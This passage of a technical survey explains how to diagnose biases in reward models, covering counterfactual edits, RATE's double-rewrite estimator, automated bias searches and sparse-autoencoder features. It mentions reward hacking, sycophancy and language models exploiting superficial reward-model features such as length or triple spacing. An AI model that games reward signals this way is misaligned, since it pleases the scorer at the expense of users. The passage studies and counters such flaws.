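A screening step described in the appendix probably explains why 65% of the fixed attributes fail both tests, which random changes would not cause. Before any editing, a language model checks that the mechanism is clearly present in the winner and absent or much weaker in the loser, and discards it otherwise. Discarded mechanisms probably count as failures, because the percentages match counts out of about 900, or three mechanisms for each of the 300 pairs. For example, if both responses are clear, "clarity" fails without the reward model scoring an edit.

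Screening rules out explanations like the egg's boiling time, which both responses share, but it also changes what the comparison measures. Among mechanisms that passed at least one test, the share that passed both was 61% for the fixed attributes, 66% for GPT-4o and 64% for the trained explainer. Random changes would give 33%, so all three methods beat chance by similar amounts. The trained explainer's advantage may come more from naming real differences between the responses more often than from identifying which differences the reward model responds to.

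A count of edits that moved the score the wrong way would help settle this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a count for a related task, where a language model judges whether a response meets a written criterion. The experiment used 493 pairs of responses, each with one written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as intended in 37.7% of pairs, changed in the opposite direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. The 37.7% success rate looks less impressive beside the 17.8%, and He and colleagues don't report how often reward models' scores moved the wrong way.

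### Training on the signal that grades the explainer

DPO raised the best explainer's pass rate on FsfairX from 32.3% to 48.4%. The training rewarded mechanisms that passed the same two tests later used to grade them, so the improvement could reflect better explanations or greater skill at passing the tests.

One strength of the method is that it trains the explainer on how the reward model reacts to edits, which is what an explanation should predict. He and colleagues tested the explainer on pairs it had not seen, and used GPT-5.4-mini for the edits in training but GPT-5-mini for those in the evaluation. They instructed the rewriting model to change as little as possible and to leave unrelated mistakes alone. Two language models rated a sample of the edits from 50 pairs, and the average ratings were all above 9 out of 10. Three training runs for RM-Mistral gave similar pass rates, averaging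 6.3 percentage points above GPT-4o and 25 above the fixed-attribute method.

They also ran a test without edits. A language-model judge saw one mechanism and the two responses in random order, and had to pick the response that the mechanism favoured. With mechanisms from the trained explainer, the judge picked the reward model's choice 91.6% of the time on FsfairX, up from 73.6% before DPO. This shows that the mechanisms describe real differences in the right direction, but not that those differences affected the score. In the egg example, "Uses headings" would lead the judge to pick A even if headings had no effect on the reward model's score.

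Even with these precautions, different rewriting models may make the same unintended changes. One published edit concerns the question "Why can cattle fly?" The losing answer is muddled, and suggests that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. To make it answer directly, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence is direct, but it also states the correct answer more clearly than anything in the original. An explainer trained on many results like this may learn to name behaviours whose edits tend to improve the response in other ways too.

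### When several changes would each be enough

Another pair in He and colleagues' appendix asks what colour results from mixing red and blue. FsfairX scored a tidy answer at −0.660 and a chatty one at −1.797, a gap of 1.137. The explainer named three mechanisms, and the team removed each one from the winner separately:

| Mechanism removed from the winner | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
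| Concise, direct wording | −1.199 | −1.859 |
| Cleaner, more organised format | −1.855 | −2.515 |
| Absence of padding and unnecessary examples | −3.277 | −3.937 |

Any one of these edits would have flipped the preference. The three changes add up to 6.3 points, more than five times the gap, so they cannot be shares of it. The answer won because of its format in the sense that it would have lost without it, and the same is true of its wording. Concise wording and the absence of padding are almost the same quality, yet removing one lowered the score by nearly three times as much as removing the other, so part of a measured effect evidently comes from how the rewriting model carries out the edit.

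The usual way to choose among several counterfactuals is to pick the smallest change that reverses the outcome. That requires a way to measure the size of a change, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different features are rarely comparable. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have raised the prediction for one student, who had a grade average of 3.3 and an entrance-exam score of 28, to the average. One measure of distance gave a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. Another, which adjusts for how much each feature normally varies, gave 3.4 and 33.4. Both answers also changed the student's race from black to white, which revealed a bias in the network.

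Text has no obvious measure of how large an edit is. Changing one digit in A's boiling time alters fewer characters than removing its headings, but it alters the meaning much more. The smallest change may also not be sensible. Image classifiers, for example, can change their answers after alterations that people can barely see. Such alterations meet the definition of a counterfactual but explain little. Language models can write edits that keep the text natural, but the developer still has to run the reward model or judge on the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that language models asked for counterfactuals to their own decisions could not reliably produce small edits that changed the decision.

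Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the smallest one, and this is also better for reward models. They caution that an attribute may have affected the decision even if no counterfactual changes it. A list of edits that flip the preference supports the claim that each edit would have been enough, but not that nothing else mattered or that the first edit listed was the main reason.

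### From single explanations to biases

Developers mostly want to know about patterns that recur across many pairs. He and colleagues looked for harmful ones in RM-Mistral by explaining 50 pairs. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model's preference differed from the human annotator's. A language model then merged the remaining mechanisms into six possible biases. The examples below are all modified versions of the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

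| Possible bias | Example of the edit |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and uses more formal wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's own figures before answering |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall, which the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
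| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a claim of 80–90% confidence |

Of the last two edits, one makes the answer firmer and the other qualifies it. Each may be right for the pairs it came from, but then neither can serve as a general rule about confidence.

Most of the six are variations on known biases towards length and style. Open-ended searches can also find less familiar ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favours responses with redundant spacing.

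He and colleagues then tried to train the biases out of each target model. They took pairs with a known human preference and rewrote the rejected response to include one of the biases found for that model. A second check removed any pair in which the chosen response was no longer better in substance. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. They also trained a control version of each model on the same total number of pairs, using only ordinary ones.

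They measured the effect on two benchmarks. RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), pairs good answers with flawed ones of similar length and structure. A flawed answer may cite false authority or leave out a necessary caveat. JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether 12 kinds of irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone, distort judgements.

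| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

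The bias pairs helped in every case, and scores on a test of general judging ability changed by less than two points. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of each improvement. Adding the bias pairs raised Skywork's score there by 0.4 points, or about four of the 967 test pairs. The bias pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, perhaps because that benchmark adds superficial features to responses much as the training data did.

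Better scores after retraining do not prove that the six biases explained RM-Mistral's original preferences. Training on rejected responses rewritten to be longer, grander or more confident could make many reward models more robust, whether or not they had those biases. The control models were trained without any rewritten responses. A fairer control would have used rewrites based on a standard list of known biases, which would have shown whether the explainer had found any biases missing from that list.

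## Estimating the average effect of an attribute on the score

Editing a response shows how one change affects the score of one text. A developer deciding whether to trust a reward model usually wants to know something broader, such as how strongly the model favours long answers in general. Reber and colleagues propose measuring this with an average causal effect, the mean difference in score between responses with an attribute and otherwise identical responses without it.

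### The case for averages

A single pair can mislead because the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the text. In the egg example, extra length raised the score almost three times as much with headings as without them.

The effect also depends on which model makes the edit. While searching for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, Wang and colleagues had three language models make the same kinds of change to the same responses. The score changes from two of these rewriters had a correlation of only 0.51 across 4,320 cases. The averages were sometimes close, though. Putting triple spaces between words raised the score by an average of 1.27, 1.20 or 1.00, depending on the rewriter.

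An analyst who reads enough pairs can find one to support almost any explanation of a reward model's preferences. Averaging over a sample chosen in advance makes such cherry-picking harder. It also estimates the size of an attribute's effect, which a list of edits that flip the preference does not.

### Why comparing group means goes wrong

One way to estimate an attribute's average effect is to sort existing responses into those with the attribute and those without it, and subtract the second group's mean score from the first's. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. The estimate can be wrong when attributes occur together. If negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the method will show an effect of sentiment even for a reward model that responds only to typos.

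Suppose a dataset contains 100 answers about eggs, with the scores used earlier. Long answers usually have headings and short ones usually don't.

| Answer | Number | Score if long | Score if short | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings | 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Long, no headings | 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Short, with headings | 10 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Short, no headings | 40 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

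The long answers average 2.22 and the short ones 1.14, so the naive estimate of the effect of length is 1.08. To find the causal effect, each answer has to be compared with its own longer or shorter version. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of these differences over all the responses:

ATE = average of [ R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) ],

where R is the reward model's score, Y(1) is a response with the attribute and Y(0) is the same response without it. Half of the 100 answers have headings, so the ATE of length is ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.75. This equals length's Shapley share when B was the reference text, because Shapley's rule also gave equal weight to the cases with and without headings.

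The average can also cover only some of the responses. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers those that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that lack it. In the example, the ATT is 0.96, because most long answers have headings, and the ATU is 0.54, because most short answers don't. A developer who wants to know how much shortening long answers would lower their scores needs the ATT, while one who worries that padding short answers would raise their scores needs the ATU.

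Reber and colleagues suggest that the two averages might also differ because human preferences are often asymmetric. That reason cannot apply directly to a scalar reward model, which gives a text the same score whether it is the original or the edited version. The averages differ only because the two groups of responses differ in ways other than the attribute.

The naive estimate of 1.08 exceeds the ATT of 0.96 by 0.12. The long answers would still outscore the short ones by that 0.12 if they were all shortened, because more of the long answers have headings.

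The naive comparison, when made among a language model's own responses, can still help predict what the model will do more of after training. Shapira and colleagues showed that training makes whatever goes with high scores more common. A developer who wants to repair the reward model needs the causal effect instead. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their estimates relate to the behaviour of a language model trained on the scores.

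### RATE: rewriting twice

A dataset usually contains only the long or the short version of an answer. A language model can write the missing version, but it tends to change other things too. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by having the model rewrite each response twice.

One of Reber and colleagues' tests asks whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel. They used GPT-4o as the rewriter and told it to change nothing else. It corrected typos anyway:

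| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the rewrite with its own rewrite gives a difference of zero, because neither text has typos. RATE uses the second comparison and discards the original's score.

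For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is therefore

R(attribute removed, then restored) − R(attribute removed),

and for a response that lacks it,

R(attribute added) − R(attribute added, then removed).

Averaging the results for responses that had the attribute gives the ATT, and averaging the rest gives the ATU. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of responses in each group. The procedure is cheap; rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

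In one published sample, the correction greatly reduces the estimated effect of length. An answer about video game controls, written mostly in lower case, scored 0.117 on the reward model ArmoRM. A longer and tidier rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite, which compares the original with the longer text, but only 0.007 with a double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten texts.

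### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. One is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o may correct typos at any rate, as long as the rate is the same when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.

The other is that the reward is additive in these changes:

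R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ).

Here W is the attribute under study, Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and ξ is everything it may change by accident. A typo must lower the score by the same number of points whether or not the attribute is present. Under both assumptions, the average of R₂ is the same for the rewrite and for the rewrite of the rewrite. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels R₂ on average and leaves the effect of W.

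RATE's estimate can be wrong if either assumption fails. In the egg example, suppose the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. RATE then compares 2.4 with 1.1 and estimates an effect of 1.3, although the true average is 0.75. The second rewrite does not correct this error, because the rewriter still changes the headings along with the length.

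Now suppose the rewriter adds headings in both directions. Its errors no longer depend on direction, but the reward is not additive, because length raises the reward more in an answer with headings. RATE compares 2.4 with 1.3 and gives an estimate of 1.1. With a rewriter that always removed headings, the estimate would be 0.4. These are the correct effects of length for answers with and without headings, respectively, but neither is the average for the dataset.

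Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, showing that imperfect rewrites can yield a causal estimate. Real rewriters will meet these assumptions only approximately. *VoirDire* (2026) analyses a related problem for language-model judges, treating accidental changes to the quality being judged and other unintended changes as separate sources of error. It proves that the resulting error stays small if the unintended changes are small relative to the intended one. This result is reassuring for a large effect, but less so for a small one such as the 0.007 above.

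### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in situations where they could predict the true effect. In one test, they estimated how much starting with a vowel changes a review's FsfairX score, which should be almost not at all. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. As they put typos into more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

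In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its output, which should also be about zero. They built a series of datasets of roughly 9,000 film reviews, ranging from one where half the reviews of each sentiment were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate changed greatly across the series. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

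A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. A further experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, because that effect should be positive. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as the researchers made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex, whereas the naive estimate rose.

An estimate that is stable in this way can still be wrong. With the rewriter that always adds headings when it lengthens an answer, RATE would give 1.3 for every mix of egg answers. Typos are also an easy test, because a rewriter has little reason to correct them more often when rewriting in one direction than in the other. A harder test would use a companion feature that the rewriter tends to add and remove along with the attribute.

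### How much reward models favour length

On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than the naive method for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, but a larger estimate for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported "length bias" of reward models may be mostly a product of naive evaluation.

This also affects claims to have fixed the bias. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may penalise complexity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a reward model's reliance on one superficial feature can lead a language model in training to exploit another, because reward models rely on several correlated features.

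Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found significant length biases in all five reward models they tested, but in different directions. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one concise (171 words on average) and one verbose (477). An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose the verbose correct answer over the incorrect one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, perhaps because their developers had tried to train out a preference for length.

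The verbose answers came from a single rewrite, so the results may also reflect other changes the rewriter made. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues avoided rewriters by putting a fixed expression of uncertainty before the answer. Adding it to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This method leaves no rewriting error to correct, but few attributes can be added with a fixed phrase.

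### Comparing the effect with people's preferences

A measured effect is a fault only if the reward model should not have it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs of responses. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, it took 100 questions, produced pairs with RATE's double rewriting, and collected three human judgements per pair.

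One study of four reward models reports how often a model prefers the version with more of the attribute, and how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. They disagreed with people least about lists, at around 15%, because people liked lists almost as much as the models did. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

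These percentages don't reflect the size of each preference, so an attribute preferred in most pairs can still have a negative average effect on the score. If a reward model scored the longer version 0.1 higher in 60% of pairs and 1.0 lower in the rest, the average effect of length would be −0.34.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to show one of the attributes. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often than people did, so training them to avoid these attributes moved them away from human preferences.

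### Searching for unknown biases

All of these studies began with a list of attributes, whereas Wang and colleagues automated the search for new attributes. They call an attribute a bias if it raises the reward model's average score but a language-model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response with the attribute in fewer than half of the pairs.

For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or questions about conspiracy theories, a language model read sampled responses with their scores and proposed attributes that might explain the high scores. The system tested each proposal by adding the attribute to existing responses. It kept the attributes that raised the reward model's score most and that the judge rated lowest, generated variations on them, and repeated the process. The search produced 17 candidates in seven topics. Ten passed a final test on new prompts, which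 required a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters.

The system discovered the effect of spacing by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led it to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. Such errors lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The search then arrived at triple spaces, which the judge preferred in only 2% of the final test pairs.

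Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of triple spaces on every topic:

| Topic | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Opinions on politics | +1.39 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

Triple spaces raise the score on 13 topics and lower it on seven, but the mean effect over all 20 is only +0.07. Taken alone, that mean would suggest that triple spaces barely affect the score. An average can therefore mislead as badly as a single case when the effects differ across prompts.

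The search also relies on single rewrites. Using three rewriters protects against the habits of any one of them, but not against changes that all three make. Some results may have another explanation. For prompts about conspiracy theories, adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but some of the published originals are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that", which almost any extra sentence might improve. Rewriting twice would not rule this out, since the second rewrite would restore the bare refusal. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would be a better control. Wang and colleagues caution that a description found by the search may be a special case of a broader bias.

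### Attributes with no single edit

Unlike adding triple spacing, making an answer more helpful involves no single obvious edit. A rewriter could add an example, correct a mistake or cut a digression, and each change could affect the score differently. Critics can therefore object that "the effect of helpfulness" has no definite value until someone specifies the edit.

Wang and colleagues' data show that the estimated effect can depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. One candidate attribute, the use of long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines in ideas for TikTok videos, raised the average score by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast.

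Reber and colleagues reply that ambiguity about interventions is unavoidable in all causal inference. They see written instructions as an advantage because the instructions can specify the intended change. "More helpful" is vague, but a researcher can ask for a response that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information, then read the results and revise the instruction. Some attributes do not apply to some texts. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment and then change it back, the result asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues avoid datasets where this happens often, and accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

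The reply makes the estimate meaningful but narrows what it describes. Rewriting a response to add relevant information usually lengthens it, and reversing the rewrite shortens it again, so RATE's estimate includes the effect of the added length. Whether it should include that effect depends on what "everything else held fixed" means. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal counterfactual as one that includes the changed attribute's own effects on other features, so length that comes from useful information counts as part of the effect of helpfulness. Reber and colleagues' definition excludes it.

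This objection applies less to comparisons between reward models, because every model can score the same rewritten texts. If the same edits change one model's scores more than another's, after adjusting for scale, the difference is real even if people disagree about what to call the edits.

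## Reading the comparison from the network's internal features

Single edits and average effects both show how a reward model's scores change when the text changes. On a rival view, this behaviour is only evidence, and an explanation must identify what the network computes.

In the egg example, removing A's headings lowers its score by 0.9. This could mean that the network detects headings, line breaks, the symbols that format a heading, or good organisation in general. But these possibilities imply different scores for an answer with numbered steps and no headings. Someone who knew which one the network detects could predict its scores for texts that nobody has edited.

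Measurements inside the network might also reveal attributes that nobody had thought of, show what else an edit had changed, and show a developer what to alter to fix a bias.

The design of most reward models helps. Because the linear head takes a weighted sum of the network's final internal state, h, the score gap is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = w · (h_A − h_B),

where w is the list of weights. Every difference that affected the preference must show up in h_A − h_B, but this is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

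### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation, such as h, as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK( E(h − b) )

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. The encoder produces one number for each feature, and there are usually many times more features than numbers in h. TopK keeps the K largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its number in z and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

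Some versions use a penalty instead of TopK to keep most features inactive. Their loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Because only a few features can be active at once, training favours directions that are useful for many texts of a particular kind. Researchers hope each direction will stand for one recognisable concept, but the loss does not require this. They usually work out what a feature means after training by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it most.

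With a sparse autoencoder on the final layer, the score gap becomes a sum over features:

score gap = Σ vᵢ × (activation of feature i on A − its activation on B) + error.

The weight vᵢ is the dot product of w with the direction of feature i, and the error is the part of the gap that the reconstruction misses. Suppose that only three features are active in the egg example and that the error is zero:

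| Feature | Weight | Activation on A | Activation on B | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cooking time | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Divides the text into sections | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Chatty wording | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Each response's weighted activations add up to its score, 2.4 for A and 1.1 for B, and the contributions add up to the difference, 1.3. Both responses gain equally from giving a cooking time, so that feature does not help A win. A wins because its advantage from having sections outweighs its disadvantage in wording.

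This sum has no joint effects to divide, unlike the earlier one for length and headings. But the interaction still happens earlier, when the network computes the features. The "sections" feature might be more active because A is long, and the table doesn't show where its activation of 2.0 came from. The formula also applies only to features that feed directly into a linear head. For a feature in an earlier layer, researchers have to remove it, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes.

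### An early search

In an early attempt in 2024, researchers examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps and used gradients to estimate which features mattered most. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the effect on the score.

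Many of the features they examined were superficial. Several responded to parts of web addresses, such as the slash after ".com", and lowered the score. A made-up address scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Other features responded to thanks, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user "you're right" and admitting to a mistake also raised scores. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but usually did not eliminate them.

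The researchers wrote these short, odd test texts by hand. A response that thanks itself is unlike anything in the training data, so the results may show more about how the model fails on strange input than about how it compares ordinary pairs. Someone might also have noticed the same habits just by reading the highest-scoring responses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists this work among the few in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task, but adds that each of these works studied a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

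### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

A more systematic study, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. The team trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from safety datasets, and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature i, they added up its activations over all chosen responses (cᵢ) and over all rejected ones (dᵢ), and calculated

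sᵢ = (cᵢ − dᵢ) / (cᵢ + dᵢ + C).

The constant C is the average of cᵢ + dᵢ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs where the chosen response was most clearly safer. They swapped the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench after they swapped 5% of the labels.

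| How the team selected pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By score gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Selecting pairs by their features damaged the model's judgement of safety but not of ordinary conversation. The team also used the features to improve the data. When it removed the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest on the same measure, safety accuracy rose to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when it removed pairs at random.

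These results show that the features can identify pairs that teach safety, but not that the original reward model relied on the features, because sᵢ depends on the labels and the activations but not on how the activations affect the score. A feature could be more active in every chosen response and still have no effect on the score. A language model that rated the pairs for safety directly might have found the same ones, so it would be a harder baseline to beat than random selection or score gaps.

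### Building the features into the model

The surest way to know that a score depends on certain features is to calculate it from them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on this principle. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of general text. They then discarded the later layers, froze the encoder and attached a linear head directly to the features, so that

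r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ.

This formula has no error term. The team trained the head and the layers below the encoder on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, without the separate ratings that named attribute heads require.

Many of the learned weights look sensible. A feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. The largest SARM model, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 scored by an ordinary Skywork reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. Its score fell to 68.4 when the team replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, so the trained features provide a benefit beyond added capacity.

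Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight would change preferences as expected. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. However, those other scores included both the rejected responses to safety prompts and the responses to every other kind of prompt. If the rejected responses' scores had also risen, the larger group could have hidden the increase, and the preferences might not have changed. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses would have been more informative.

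SARM explains its own scores exactly, but it is a new reward model and cannot explain an existing one. Training the lower layers may also have changed what the features respond to. The frozen encoder was trained to represent the original language model's activations, and the second stage of training doesn't ensure that it represents the new ones well. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having GPT-4o label the features after training.

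### Whether the labels fit

A language model writes each of those labels to fit a handful of texts that strongly activate the feature. The label may miss what the texts have in common, or what the feature does at weaker activations.

Some of SARM's published examples fit their labels poorly. The feature labelled as ethical considerations also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature for derogatory and offensive content responds to a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. A reader who sees only the label could misunderstand why a response gained or lost points.

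*SAFER* contains a more serious example. Its top-ranked feature has an sᵢ of 0.59, so it is much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which annotators for a safety dataset would presumably reject. This may be because the feature responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm. In that case, "refuses harmful requests" might better describe its role in the preference, though still not quite accurately.

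Shi and colleagues defend automatic labelling mainly by comparing GPT-4o with human annotators. For 500 randomly selected features, the two gave the same safety rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. This supports GPT-4o's judgement of the texts it saw, but it doesn't show that a label predicts which new texts will activate the feature. People who see the same unrepresentative examples could make the same mistake.

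### Whether simpler methods do as well

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, so it should reveal something that simpler methods miss. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained to detect one chosen concept from the activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the features that differed most between the two classes and compared it with five standard methods trained on the full activations. They then tested whether adding this probe to the five methods improved results when the best method was picked using validation data. With plenty of data, the probe was the best choice on 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance. It gave no meaningful benefit when examples were scarce or one class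 was rare. Feature-based probes also often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

The features could still help explain the failures. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, one of the top eight features was labeled "mentions of living rooms", while another concerned objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved performance on the altered test texts.

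In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for reward models. They left a language model unchanged and used an existing sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that were active more often on preferred responses and 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. They measured how far each activation pointed in the directions of those 256 features, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of networks given other inputs, all taken from the same layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

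| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that people's preferences are based on the selected features. The scoring network also has a hidden layer, so the gap between two responses' scores is not a weighted sum of features.

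Liu and colleagues reply that the selected directions work better on new kinds of text. They filtered a language model's own responses with each reward model before training it further. The language models trained after filtering with the selected directions scored 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points higher than those trained after filtering with the full activation. This advantage is small, and it conflicts with what Kantamneni and colleagues found for altered test texts.

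A better defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, while probes can only detect concepts chosen in advance. This makes autoencoders useful for finding unknown biases in a reward model. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could reproduce much of what the features revealed about faulty datasets and misleading correlations. Autoencoders therefore need to be compared with other open-ended methods, such as asking a language model to propose biases from high-scoring responses.

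### Removing one direction

For a known bias, a developer can test whether the score depends on an internal direction by removing it. Fein and colleagues did this in their study of five reward models. To find a direction for length, they took the average final-layer activation on verbose correct answers, subtracted the average on concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. Calling this direction p, the edit replaces each activation h with

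h − (p · h)p.

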